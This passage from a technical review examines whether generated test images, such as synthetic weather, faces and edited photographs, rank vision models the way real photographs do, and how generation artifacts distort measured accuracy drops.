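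The drops from the Cityscapes score match less well between real and generated snow than the snow scores do. SegFormer loses less than MobileNet on real snow (23.6 points against 32.9) but more on generated snow (37.0 against 35.1). The baseline is real photographs, so the drop on generated snow mixes the effect of snow with the generator gap, the change in accuracy that comes from generation itself. Generated base images of clear streets would have separated the two.

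The generated images also underestimated scores in fog and overestimated many models' scores at night. Models scored around 40% to 50% in generated fog but roughly 50% to 80% in real fog. Their scores on real night images ranged from near zero to about 40%. A developer could therefore use these tests to discard weak models, which Loiseau and colleagues recommend as a first step, but not to predict how well a model will do in real fog.

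The agreement is also weaker for individual object classes. The appendix to *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* gives a separate correlation for each class. For cars it is between 0.61 and 0.78 in every condition, but for riders it ranges from 0.16 in India to 0.55 at night, and for bicycles in India it is −0.16. Loiseau and colleagues note that bicycles are rare in the real Indian images, so noise in the real scores may be part of the problem. Whatever the cause, a good correlation for the average score is little evidence of how well the test ranks models on cyclists.

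### Better generators and more images

Five kinds of test images have been used to predict the same models' scores in real fog. Scores on images with ImageNet-C's fog filter had a correlation of 0.70 with the real scores, lower than the 0.78 for unaltered Cityscapes photographs. The correlation was 0.77 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.82 for those from a physics-based simulator and 0.89 for those from SDXL. The simulator computes how fog affects a scene, so it needs expert knowledge of each new condition, whereas the generators need only a new phrase.

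SDXL gave higher correlations than the smaller model for India, fog and rain, but slightly lower ones for snow and night. An older type of generator, trained on real photographs of the bad conditions, produced correlations between 0.81 and 0.84 for rain, snow and night.

Realism is a plausible criterion for choosing generated test images. A common measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a network extracts from two sets of images. A lower FID means the sets are more alike.

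| Test images | Distance to real night | Correlation for night | Distance to real fog | Correlation for fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes photographs | 236.5 | 0.39 | 184.8 | 0.78 |
| Older generator | 254.2 | 0.83 | – | – |
| Fog simulator | – | – | 182.8 | 0.82 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 180.2 | 0.85 | 163.3 | 0.77 |

Measured by FID, the older generator's night images were further from real night photographs than ordinary daytime Cityscapes images were, yet they predicted real night scores far better. The fog simulator's images were further from real fog than Stable Diffusion's, yet they predicted real fog scores slightly better. FID is a poor way to choose a test because it mixes the effect of the weather with every other difference between Cityscapes and ACDC, including street layout.

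Having people select realistic images did help in a related experiment. Loiseau and colleagues also used the generator to insert unfamiliar objects into street scenes and measured how well the models detected them. On one standard measure, the correlation with real results was 0.64 for all 23,040 images and 0.82 for the 656 images people had selected.

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) uses a jury of vision-language models to judge edited images automatically. The jury accepted the best generative edits of 40 clear-day images about 3.6 times as often as the best rule-based ones. For most conditions, it accepted the best generative edits at least as often as real photographs of bad weather. These results are encouraging about image quality, but the study did not test whether the edits rank models as real shifts do.

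The number of images is a smaller problem. In tests with up to 2,000 generated images per condition, the correlations stabilized after about 500. More images reduce the noise in each model's score, but they don't make unrealistic fog look more realistic.

### Does generated rain predict rain in particular?

The correlations above pair each generated condition with its real counterpart, so they don't show whether generated snow would have predicted real rain just as well. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a competition for street-scene models, suggests that it probably would have. The paper compares the entrants on several real and synthetic sets, using a score that combines accuracy with measures of how well a model's confidence reflects its errors.

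| Synthetic test | Real fog | Real night | Real rain | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the lens | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Lens flare | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Random textures on road and pavement | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Synthetic raindrops predicted real fog better than they predicted real rain. Lens flare and scrambled road surfaces, both unrelated to rain, predicted real rain at 0.94. Many of the nearly 100 entries were variants of a few methods, and the score isn't plain accuracy, so small differences in the table mean little. The overall pattern is still hard to reconcile with the idea that each synthetic test measures robustness to its own condition.

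Raindrops on a lens also differ from a wet street. Real rain and real snow ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, so no synthetic test could predict one much better than the other. Night correlated less strongly with the other three real conditions, at 0.72 to 0.80, and all three synthetic tests in the table predicted it least well.

Loiseau and colleagues found something similar when they used generated images to correct models' overconfidence. Images generated from a long list of prompts improved all 40 models on real rain, even when the rain prompt was left out. This lack of specificity is harmless when choosing a model that copes with bad conditions in general, but it matters when a developer wants to use a generated rain test to tell whether rain, rather than some other weakness, is the problem to fix.

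### Generated weather on single objects

For pictures of single objects, the closest comparison covers one network. The ResNet-50 that Dünkel and colleagues trained on OOD-CV kept its accuracy of about 95% on generated weather up to a severity of 1.5, on a scale that ran to 3, and then lost most in fog. Its scores on the real photographs were much lower:

| Real OOD-CV weather | Photographs | Accuracy (%) |
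|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3 |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2 |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5 |
| Unclear which | 129 | 66.7 |

The last row supports their view that the real photographs are harder for reasons other than weather, including objects partly out of view. It covers photographs from the weather set in which an automatic labeller could not confidently find snow, rain or fog. If weather caused most of the errors, accuracy should be higher on these photographs, but it is about the same.

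The rival explanation is that the generated weather is too easy. Dünkel and colleagues asked people to check images from their main benchmark, and the intended shift was clearly visible in only 49% of images at severity 1.5, but in 84% at 2.5. That could explain much of the flat stretch at the start. They also switched off the weather adjustment during the first steps of generation to preserve the object's shape and position. This makes the comparison better controlled, but it may also prevent the snow from hiding the object as a real snowdrift would.

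Both explanations probably hold, but one network's scores aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. That would require clear-weather photographs with the same resolution and framing as the weather photographs. If the network scored about 68% on those too, image quality would explain the gap, whereas a score of 95% would mean the generated weather was too mild. The fog figure is too imprecise to help much, since 24 photographs give an interval from 43% to 79%. Measuring ranking agreement would require several models, and this comparison has only one.

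Some indirect evidence suggests that the generated shifts resemble real ones. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on half ImageNet photographs and half their own generated images, which include cartoons, sculptures and tattoos. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its ordinary accuracy fell by 2 points. The gain shows that the generated styles share useful features with real renditions, but it doesn't show that models would rank in the same order on both.

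### Rankings that depend on severity

*CNS-Bench* also shows why a generated test may agree with a real one at one strength and disagree at another. These are two models' accuracies, averaged over its 14 shifts:

| Severity | ConvNeXt-B (%) | CLIP ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 87 |
| 1 | 92 | 87 |
| 1.5 | 89 | 86 |
| 2 | 85 | 85 |
| 2.5 | 79 | 82 |

ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network trained on ImageNet, starts 6 points ahead of CLIP and ends 3 points behind it. Part of CLIP's advantage might come from the filter that chose the images, since the filter uses CLIP. But the ranking also changes among models the filter doesn't use, depending on the shift. The ranking of five architectures changed under the painting style described earlier, but stayed the same at all severities of the cartoon style.

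Correcting for ordinary accuracy can also change the ranking. By the benchmark's main measure, the transformer DeiT3 was more robust than ConvNeXt-B. After Dünkel and colleagues subtracted the accuracy predicted from each model's score on unshifted images, ConvNeXt ranked higher. The slope of the relation between unshifted and shifted accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 2.5 across shifts and severities, so no single correction works for all of them.

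An evaluator who wants to predict real results must therefore match the severity of the shift as well as its type. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, uses statistics that distinguish real rain and snow from clear weather, and requires every synthetic severity to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. The paper states that this checks appearance, not whether robustness rankings carry over to real weather.

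### Searched and generated pictures of the same colours

*CIFAR-10-Warehouse* (Sun, Leng and colleagues, 2024) contains 180 test sets for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Of these, 143 come from image searches for a class and a colour, such as yellow dogs, sometimes with the word "cartoon". The other 37 come from Stable Diffusion, using similar colour and cartoon prompts plus some unnatural combinations of object, background and style. The collection therefore has real and generated versions of roughly the same attribute shifts.

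Sun and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 in 11 ways and published the accuracy of each version on four sets of images, two collected from search sites and two generated. They did not correlate accuracy on the two kinds of images, so the table gives Spearman correlations calculated from their figures, which measure how well the rankings of the 11 training methods agree. Each search site is weighted equally.

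| Generated test | Searched photographs | Searched cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs by colour | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Cartoons by colour | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Unnatural combinations | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Rankings on the generated photographs agreed least with rankings on the searched photographs they were meant to resemble, probably because the generated ones were too easy. All 11 methods scored between 98.5% and 98.9% on them, leaving almost no difference to rank them by. Generated cartoons were harder and gave a better ranking, but it matched the ranking on real photographs as closely as the ranking on real cartoons. As with the synthetic raindrops, the agreement isn't specific to the attribute.

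Eleven methods are too few for firm conclusions. The interval for the correlation of 0.84 runs from 0.38 to 0.96, and the interval for 0.58 includes zero. One method came last on every kind of test, which raises all six correlations. At most, this comparison suggests that a generated test needs to be hard enough to separate the models.

Sun and colleagues thought that generated images were easier because they tend to show large, distinct objects in high quality. Their evidence is confounded because the models had trained on generated images. A network trained on a single generated set scored 95.4% on generated photographs by colour and an average of 80.7% on ones found by search, as one would expect from familiarity alone. *GenSyn10* (2026) avoids this problem by testing classifiers trained on real CIFAR-10 photographs. The best classified 96.86% of images from three recent generators correctly,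 so generated pictures of these simple classes do seem to be easy.

The searched photographs are also relevant to the dispute about OOD-CV. The network trained on one generated set scored 90.9% on photographs from Pexels, a stock-photography site, and 69.7% on photographs from the search engine Baidu, although both sets of photographs came from searches by class and colour. The source of a real photograph can change accuracy by 21 points, nearly as much as the gap that Dünkel and colleagues attributed partly to image quality.

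### Faces, cats and bears

The largest comparison from 2026 is on face recognition, in which a model decides whether two pictures show the same person. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran 24 models on 12 generated sets of faces and seven real benchmarks. Some of the real benchmarks stress a particular attribute, such as profile views or large age differences, but the generated sets do not isolate any attribute.

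The table shows five of the 12 sets. The two correlations are averages over the seven real benchmarks and use the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where a model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects pairs equally often. The distance is the FID to five of those benchmarks. It was calculated with a face-recognition network, so it isn't comparable with the figures for street scenes.

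| Generated faces | Pearson | Spearman | Distance to real faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.98 | 0.89 | 32 to 64 |
| Vec2Face | 0.98 | 0.89 | 52 to 92 |
| CemiFace | 0.97 | 0.65 | 26 to 58 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.85 | −0.10 | 122 to 182 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.31 | −0.38 | 230 to 352 |

SynMulti-PIE has a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the real benchmarks but ranks the models no better than chance. A few models scoring far below the rest would be enough to produce the high correlation. The street-scene results of Loiseau and colleagues are also Pearson correlations, so high values don't by themselves show that the generated shifts rank models correctly.

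Images very unlike real faces made bad tests, but among the better sets, closeness to real faces did not predict how well a set's model rankings matched those from real images. CemiFace was closer to real faces than Vec2Face, but its rankings matched less well. The two sets designed for testing, SynMulti-PIE and ControlFace10k, had the lowest average Spearman correlations in the study. The two sets with the highest correlations had been designed for training, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that varied pictures of each person, with clear differences between people, make a set useful for both training and testing.

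The study also measured how well the real benchmarks agree with one another, which most studies do not. On the strictest measure, which allows no false matches, the real benchmarks' average correlations with one another ranged from 0.58 to 0.78, and MorphFace's average correlation with them was 0.79. A generated test can hardly do better than that. Two of the 24 models, however, had trained on faces from Vec2Face's own generator, which could affect their rank on the Vec2Face test. MorphFace and Vec2Face did well on all seven real benchmarks, including those that stressed neither pose nor age. They are therefore good general tests of face recognition, but their success is not evidence that accuracy under a generated change of pose predicts accuracy under a real one.

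*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports a looser agreement between results on generated and real images. The study used several generators to recreate ImageNet photographs of four big cats and four bears, then trained classifiers on the generated images alone. Their error on generated test images indicated roughly how large their error on real photographs would be. This study also did not deliberately change any attribute in the generated images.

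### Texture and material

None of these studies compares generated and real changes to an object's material or texture, so they don't show whether the generated changes rank classifiers as real ones do. *ImageNet-D* contains generated textures and materials, but ObjectNet, the real test set paired with it in the worked example, varies background, rotation and viewpoint, so agreement between the two can't validate the material images. There is similarly little evidence for vision-language models that answer questions in words, because the large comparisons above cover segmentation, face recognition and ordinary classifiers.

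Part of the real data for texture already exists. OOD-CV includes a labelled set of photographs of objects with unusual textures, covering the same ten classes as its weather photographs, but Dünkel and colleagues used only the weather photographs. Researchers could generate images with matching textures for those classes, run several dozen classifiers on both sets and correct for ordinary accuracy. For material, they would first have to find or photograph enough real objects made of unusual substances.

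## Do failures found in synthetic images recur in real photographs?

When researchers rebuilt rendered scenes with real objects and photographed them, a classifier's successes and failures usually recurred. There is much less evidence for images from text-to-image models. Some of the failures found in these images also appear in photographs, but many did not recur, and others have never been checked against photographs.

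A failure can be a single scene the model gets wrong or a subgroup, such as flies on flowers, where errors are unusually common.

### Eighty scenes rebuilt in a studio

Leclerc and colleagues tested individual scenes. They built a digital copy of a studio room, including its lighting, and collected eight physical objects with matching 3D models. Some models came from an existing collection, and they made the rest by scanning objects they had bought. They rendered the objects in the digital room in many poses and positions and ran a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet on the renderings. For each object, they picked five renderings that the network classified correctly and five that it got wrong.

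They then recreated all 80 scenes in the real room. They placed each object roughly, then lined it up using their own phone app, which laid a see-through copy of the rendering over the camera's view. The network was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both in 85% of the scenes (about 68 of 80).

The paper divides this agreement into two rates, in which "positive" means a correct classification:

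$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{scenes correct in both}}{\text{scenes correct in the rendering}}$$

$$\text{negative predictive value} = \frac{\text{scenes wrong in both}}{\text{scenes wrong in the rendering}}$$

A developer looking for weaknesses mainly needs the negative predictive value, the chance that a failure in simulation is also a failure in reality.

The agreement, 68 matches in 80, is well above chance. Half of each object's renderings were failures, so unrelated results would match 50% of the time, however easy or hard the object was. The 95% interval for the match rate is 76% to 91%, but this is too narrow because the ten scenes for each object share a 3D model and aren't independent.

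Results on synthetic images and real photographs agreed less often for metallic objects, such as the hammer and drill, than for the bowl, mug and sandal. Scanning doesn't capture how metal reflects light, and it tends to store reflections as part of the object's colour. Leclerc and colleagues adjusted the surfaces by hand and suspect that more precise adjustment would raise agreement. The differences between objects are tentative because each object had only ten photographs, so one changed result moves its agreement rate by 10 percentage points.

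The network recognised the rendered mug much less often than it recognised ImageNet's photographs of mugs. Its failures on the rendering tended to recur in photographs of the same mug, so the mug is probably hard to recognise rather than badly rendered.

The 85% applies only to changes of pose, position and orientation. In simulation, Leclerc and colleagues also found that covering objects in animal-skin textures cut accuracy by 90% to 95%, and that average accuracy was five times lower on a pier than in a factory yard. They didn't rebuild those scenes, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether failures caused by background and texture, the attributes that synthetic tests most often change, recur in real photographs.

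They did check two other findings about the mug against existing photographs. As the renderings had suggested, the network did poorly on ImageNet validation photographs in which the handle was hidden, and it did worse when the camera was higher. These checks used few pictures, because the validation set has only 50 photographs per class. A third finding, that the liquid inside the mug affects the prediction, comes from renderings alone. The network made the same prediction for every mixture of water, milk and coffee at only 20.7% of the viewpoints.

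### When failures are rare

The 85% depends on the even split between successes and failures. If a share $f$ of the renderings are failures, overall agreement is a weighted average of the positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV):

$$\text{agreement} = (1-f)\,\text{PPV} + f\,\text{NPV}$$

When half of the renderings are failures ($f = 0.5$), an agreement of 85% could come from a PPV of 95% and an NPV of 75%, or the reverse. If only 5% of the renderings were failures, the same values would give an agreement of 76% in the first case and 94% in the second. A developer therefore cannot tell from agreement alone whether a particular failure is real.

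The predictive values can also change when failures are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 34 of the 40 scenes in each half of the experiment matched. The photographs would then include 40 failures, of which the renderings had caught 34, or 85%. They would also include 40 successes, of which the renderings had wrongly marked 6 as failures, or 15%. If these two rates hold elsewhere, and the model fails on a share $\pi$ of real scenes, then

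$$\text{NPV} = \frac{0.85\,\pi}{0.85\,\pi + 0.15\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 scenes.

| Real failure rate | Real failures caught | False alarms | NPV | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,250 | 750 | 85% | 85% |
| 20% | 1,700 | 1,200 | 59% | 96% |
| 5% | 425 | 1,425 | 23% | 99% |
| 1% | 85 | 1,485 | 5% | 99.8% |

Overall agreement is 85% in every row. But at a real failure rate of 5%, fewer than a quarter of the scenes that fail when rendered also fail in real photographs, and predicting success for every scene would be right 95% of the time. The simulator would still be useful, because a scene that fails when rendered is more than four times as likely to fail in a real photograph as a scene chosen at random.

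The table is probably too pessimistic. Networks tend to be confident about ordinary scenes, so false alarms should be less common among them than among the odd poses in the experiment. But the original values can't both apply unchanged, because if 15% of the scenes that succeed in simulation failed in reality, the real failure rate could not be as low as 5%.

### Searching for failures with text-to-image models

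Three studies used text-to-image models to search for failures. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) generated images of one class, used another model to caption the ones that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and generated new images from those captions. They counted a caption as a discovery if it raised the error rate.

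*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) specified the conditions in advance. Its method, PromptAttack, varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background in pictures of minivans. It tested 1,230 of the 18,720 possible combinations, chosen so that every combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once.

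*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits real photographs. A language model changes one element of a photograph's caption, and a diffusion model alters the photograph to match.

The three studies differ greatly in how far they checked their findings on unedited photographs:

| Study | Photographs | How the researchers found them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues, main check | 30 for each of four searches, covering two failures | Google Image Search | Both failures recurred |
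| Wiles and colleagues, larger check | The first 100 results for each description, covering 36 failures | Automatic download from Google Image Search | 6 recurred, 30 did not |
| Metzen and colleagues | 16, for one failure | Automatic search of LAION-5B, a web-image collection, then selection by hand | The failure recurred |
| Prabhu and colleagues | No new ones | – | Untested |

### Flies on flowers and crayfish in nets

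The ResNet-50 mistook 0.0014% of generated flies for bees, but 0.72% when the prompt described them on a flower. It mistook 0.00047% of generated crayfish for chain-link fences, but 1.73% when they were in a net. The same descriptions also raised these error rates in images from two other generators, so the failures weren't specific to one generator.

In the Google photographs, 0 of 30 results for "fly" were misclassified as bees, compared with 2 of 30 for "fly on flower". Similarly, 0 of 30 results for "crayfish" were misclassified as fences, compared with 4 of 30 for "crayfish in net". Neither increase is statistically significant alone. But if the setting made no difference, there would be only about a 1.4% chance that all six errors came from the searches that named a setting, so at least one of the failures probably recurs in real photographs.

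The error rates in the photographs, however, were 7% and 13%, several times higher than in the generated images. Generated images were easier in general. The network's overall error rate on flies was 0.48% for generated images and 8% for ImageNet's test photographs. Generators also don't reproduce how often things occur in nature. Wiles and colleagues found blue crayfish in 9% of a sample of generated crayfish pictures, while an estimated one crayfish in 10,000 is blue.

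Their larger check had similar results. The table shows four of the six failures that recurred, with photograph results averaged over five ResNet-50s. Each cell gives the rate of the specific error before and after adding the description.

| Object and mistaken label | Added description | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin as hummingbird | Flying | 0.003% → 7.4% | 1.1% → 10.3% |
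| African chameleon as agama | Orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15% → 1.0% | 1.7% → 4.4% |
| Lighthouse as submarine | On a small island at the horizon | 0.04% → 12.5% | 0.4% → 2.7% |
| Lighter as candle | With a flame | 5.4% → 41.7% | 0.7% → 2.6% |

The descriptions raised the error rate in both kinds of image, but by very different amounts. For the other 30 failures, the specific error never appeared in the photographs, with or without the description. Wiles and colleagues suggest there were too few photographs for it to show up. That is plausible for oystercatchers in flight, which the network mistook for albatrosses in only 0.52% of generated images.

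Chance is a poor explanation for why the six failures with error rates of 12.5% or more in generated images did not appear in photographs. In generated images, the network mistook a white feather boa for a Maltese dog 42% of the time and an envelope with a red dot for a ping-pong ball 75% of the time. Even at an error rate of 12.5%, the chance of seeing no such error in 100 matching photographs is about two in a million. Either the searches returned few pictures that matched the description, or these failures are much rarer in photographs. Because the pictures were downloaded automatically, it is unclear which explanation is correct.

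### An orange minivan in the snow

PromptAttack's main example is a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. VGG16 labelled 25% of the generated pictures as snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%. Metzen and colleagues took ConvNeXt-B's success as evidence that the pictures showed minivans.

On the 16 photographs, VGG16 made the snowplow error 8 times and ConvNeXt-B made it 6 times, so the failure recurred but the large difference between the networks did not. The 95% interval for ConvNeXt-B's error rate on the photographs is 18% to 61%, far above its 1% on generated pictures, so a developer who chose it to avoid this error would still have encountered it.

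The check had no comparison photographs of minivans in ordinary settings, so it doesn't establish that the snow, colour and viewpoint caused the errors. Metzen and colleagues didn't report checking their other findings against real photographs. The most serious of these is that one network, limited to the labels "homo" and "ape", classified up to 25% of the generated pictures of some groups of people as "ape". Metzen and colleagues note that the generated people looked alike and didn't fully represent the group in the prompt.

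### Edited photographs without a new photograph

A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.9% on 750 ImageNet photographs to 74.0% on nearly 800 versions edited with LANCE. As a control, Prabhu and colleagues passed the original photographs through the generator without changing the caption, and accuracy stayed at 79.9%. Reconstruction alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, but an edit changes more of the image than reconstruction does and can introduce its own errors.

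Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited images and judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the other 5% no longer show the labelled object, they could account for about 4 of the 6 points of accuracy lost, since the network would otherwise have recognised about 80% of them.

The network became less confident that an image showed a dog sled when the edit changed the dogs' breed, even to another breed that commonly pulls sleds. An existing set of photographs supports a different finding, that the network relies on background colour to recognise howler monkeys, but it does not support the finding about breeds. Prabhu and colleagues caution that results for single images need more investigation before anyone treats them as a systematic bias. Sorting existing photographs of dog sleds by breed would be an easy first step.

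### Why web photographs are a weaker check

A staged photograph can reproduce the scene in which the model failed, while a photograph from the web usually matches only a description of it. Flies photographed on flowers may also look more like bees than other flies do, because many flies that visit flowers are hoverflies, which have bee-like stripes. The error rate would then rise even if the network ignored the flower. Wiles and colleagues attribute the error to over-reliance on the flower, but testing that would require photographs of the same fly on and off a flower.

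The search can also bias the result. A search for crayfish in nets may favour pictures in which the net is prominent, which would make fence errors more common. A search for jeeps in the snow may return a jeep with a plough attached, for which "snowplow" is a reasonable label. People can remove such pictures by hand, but they should do it without seeing the model's predictions.

The minivan photographs also aren't independent of the generated pictures, because they come from LAION-5B, and Stable Diffusion, which made the pictures, was trained on images from that dataset. Web searches work worst for the unusual combinations that developers most need to test.

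Web photographs offer more variety than the 80 staged ones, which show eight objects in one room. A search can return photographs covering hundreds of different animals, places and cameras. Searching is better for finding out whether an error is common, although staging is better for testing whether a particular change causes it.

### When a failure doesn't recur

A replication may fail only because it used too few photographs. If the real error rate is $r$, the chance that the network makes no errors on $n$ photographs is $(1-r)^n$. If the rate for real crayfish in nets were 1.73%, as it was for generated ones, there would be a 59% chance that the network classified none of 30 photographs as a fence. It would take 172 photographs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. Wiles and colleagues also found that the network misclassified generated Persian cats on green backgrounds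 as snow leopards 0.0032% of the time. At that rate, it would take about 94,000 real photographs to have the same 95% chance of seeing the error.

A photograph taken to match the prompt can also show the wrong scene, because generated images often don't match their prompts. Metzen and colleagues asked for minivans in front of a "lightning house" and mostly got well-lit houses with no lightning. A photograph of a minivan in a thunderstorm would therefore test a scene that the network had never failed on. It is safer to copy the generated image than the prompt. It is also safer to keep everything else typical of the training data, because a photograph of an empty plate on grass, for example, tests the missing food as well as the grass.

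A slight change in angle or light can change a network's answer, so even a photograph that closely matches a rendering can give a different result. If a second photograph of the same arrangement changed the result 10% of the time, a rendering as good as a photograph would agree with the first photograph only 90% of the time. Taking several photographs of each arrangement would show how much of the studio experiment's 15% disagreement came from variation between photographs and how much came from the renderings.

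## How do generation artifacts distort the measured drop?

If a model fails on a generated image but succeeds on a matching photograph, the generator may have caused the failure. Generated images can also be so easy that they hide a weakness. To separate these effects, one can write the gap between accuracy on ordinary photographs and accuracy on generated images with the attribute as a sum:

$$A_{\text{photo}} - A_{\text{shifted}} = E + G + C + W + I$$

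- $E$ is the effect of the intended attribute, the accuracy a model would lose if nothing else changed.
- $G$ is the generator gap, $A_{\text{photo}} - A_{\text{base}}$. It is positive if generated images are harder than photographs and negative if they are easier.
- $C$ is the confounding shift, the cost of unintended changes that come with the attribute, as when a prompt for snow also makes the object smaller.
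- $W$ is the cost of wrong or missing objects, beyond those already in the base images.
- $I$ is the interaction, the amount by which the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate ones.

Measuring the drop from the base images removes the generator gap and leaves the rest:

$$A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{shifted}} = E + C + W + I$$

Missing objects alone can produce a sizeable drop. Suppose 1% of the base images and 10% of the shifted images lack the labeled object, and a model gets all of those wrong and 80% of the others right in both sets. Its accuracy is 79.2% on the base images and 72.0% on the shifted ones, so the attribute appears to lower accuracy by 7.2 points when it has no effect on the model. Most test builders therefore filter out images that lack the object.

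### Plates in the grass

A synthetic test set can exaggerate the effect of a background if the generated objects don't look like those in the training data. Vendrow and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained classifier on generated images of plates in the grass. When they prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", the classifier's accuracy on the resulting images was 2%. When they generated plates that matched ImageNet's, accuracy fell only from 90% to 75%.

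The difference was the food, which plain Stable Diffusion almost always left out, even when the prompt didn't mention grass. To test whether this mattered, Vendrow and colleagues generated empty plates with the ImageNet-matched method, and accuracy was 6%. The four results form a small experiment:

| Plates | Ordinary setting | In the grass | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet, usually with food | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
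| Empty | 6% | 2% | 4 points |

If we use the 90% as the accuracy on photographs, the total loss is 88 points. Grass alone lowers accuracy by 15 points and missing food alone lowers it by 84, so the interaction is −11 points. Vendrow and colleagues call the missing food a confounding shift. In the sum above, it counts toward the generator gap because it also affects images generated without the grass. The 2% comes from plain Stable Diffusion and the other three figures come from the matched method, so other differences between the two methods may also contribute.

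Using base images from plain Stable Diffusion would not have solved the problem. If the classifier had recognised 6% of those too, the drop would have been 4 points, about a quarter of the effect of grass on plates with food. Subtraction removes the generator gap but not the interaction, because accuracy that starts at 6% can fall by at most 6 points.

The drops are more consistent when measured in odds. On plates with food, grass lowered the odds of a correct answer from 9:1 to 3:1, a factor of 3. On empty plates, it lowered them by a factor of about 3.1. The match is partly luck, because rounding alone could put the second factor anywhere from 2.3 to 4.6. Still, the grass may have had a similar effect in both cases, even though the drops in percentage points differ almost fourfold.

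Vendrow and colleagues then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and ran a ResNet-50 on the pictures. They say the results confirm that the model fails because the plate is empty, not because it is in the grass. They show the predicted class for each photograph but no accuracy rates, so the photographs are evidence about the cause but don't measure the size of the effect. The original 2% did reflect a real weakness, but an evaluator would have wrongly attributed it to the grass.

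### Learning a word for each class

The matched plates came from textual inversion, which also produced the learned class words described earlier. A text-to-image model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Textual inversion adds a new word and searches for the embedding that best describes a set of example pictures, without changing the rest of the model.

The search uses the generator's own training task. The program takes a photograph of a plate from ImageNet, adds known noise to it, and has the model predict that noise from the noisy picture and a prompt such as "a photo of a S", where S is the new word. It then adjusts the embedding of S to make the prediction better. For class $c$, the learned embedding is

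$$v_c = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\psi(x_t,\, t,\, \text{prompt}(v)) \big\rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the photograph after noise $\epsilon$ has been added at step $t$, and $\epsilon_\psi$ is the model's prediction. Vendrow and colleagues ran 3,000 steps of this for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The learned word can capture features that the class name leaves out, such as the food on a plate, the subspecies of a wolf or the style of columns on a bridge.

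Dünkel and colleagues measured the effect on 100 randomly chosen classes. Replacing ordinary class names with learned words made the generated images more like ImageNet's, lowering the Fréchet Inception Distance from 33.8 to 27.1, and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on them from 68% to 74%. In another of their experiments, a ResNet-50 scored 80% on ImageNet's validation photographs. If that figure also holds for the 100 classes, the learned words closed about half of the 12-point accuracy gap between photographs and generated images.

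Matching ImageNet helps isolate the effect of grass, but it also reproduces ImageNet's biases. A restaurant that wants to detect empty plates would learn little from a test in which nearly every plate holds food. The base images need to match the conditions in which the model will be used, which may differ from its training data.

### Images that are too typical

Classifiers can also score higher on generated images than on photographs. In the finished *CNS-Bench*, ResNet-50 scored 91% on the base images, 11 points more than on ImageNet's photographs. Part of this difference comes from filtering out images that show the wrong object, and the benchmark's 100 classes may be easier than average. Strong and weak networks score about the same on the base images. ResNet-18 scored 90% and ResNet-152 scored 89%, although ResNet-152 is clearly better on photographs.

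The measured drop is smaller when the base images are easy. The table shows the drop if an attribute always divides the odds of a correct answer by 3, as grass did for plates with food.

| Accuracy on base images | Accuracy with the attribute | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.1% | 1.9 points |
| 95% | 86.4% | 8.6 points |
| 90% | 75.0% | 15.0 points |
| 80% | 57.1% | 22.9 points |
| 50% | 25.0% | 25.0 points |
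| 6% | 2.1% | 3.9 points |

A model with 80% accuracy on photographs and 95% on base images would lose 23 percentage points on real grass and 9 on generated grass, even if the generated grass were perfect. Comparing the odds of a correct answer, rather than accuracy, would correct for this as long as the attribute has the same effect on easy and hard images. That assumption often fails. Snow, for example, may matter only when the object is small or partly hidden. If the generator rarely produces such objects, no correction can recover the missing cases.

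The best evidence that newer generators produce overly typical images comes from research on training. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, used 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make training sets for 200 ImageNet classes. Each set had 500 images per class, with only the class name as the prompt. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set, then tested it on new images from the same generator and on real photographs. These are six of the results:

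| Generator | Year | Accuracy on its own images | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 51.6% | 30.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 93.3% | 24.7% |
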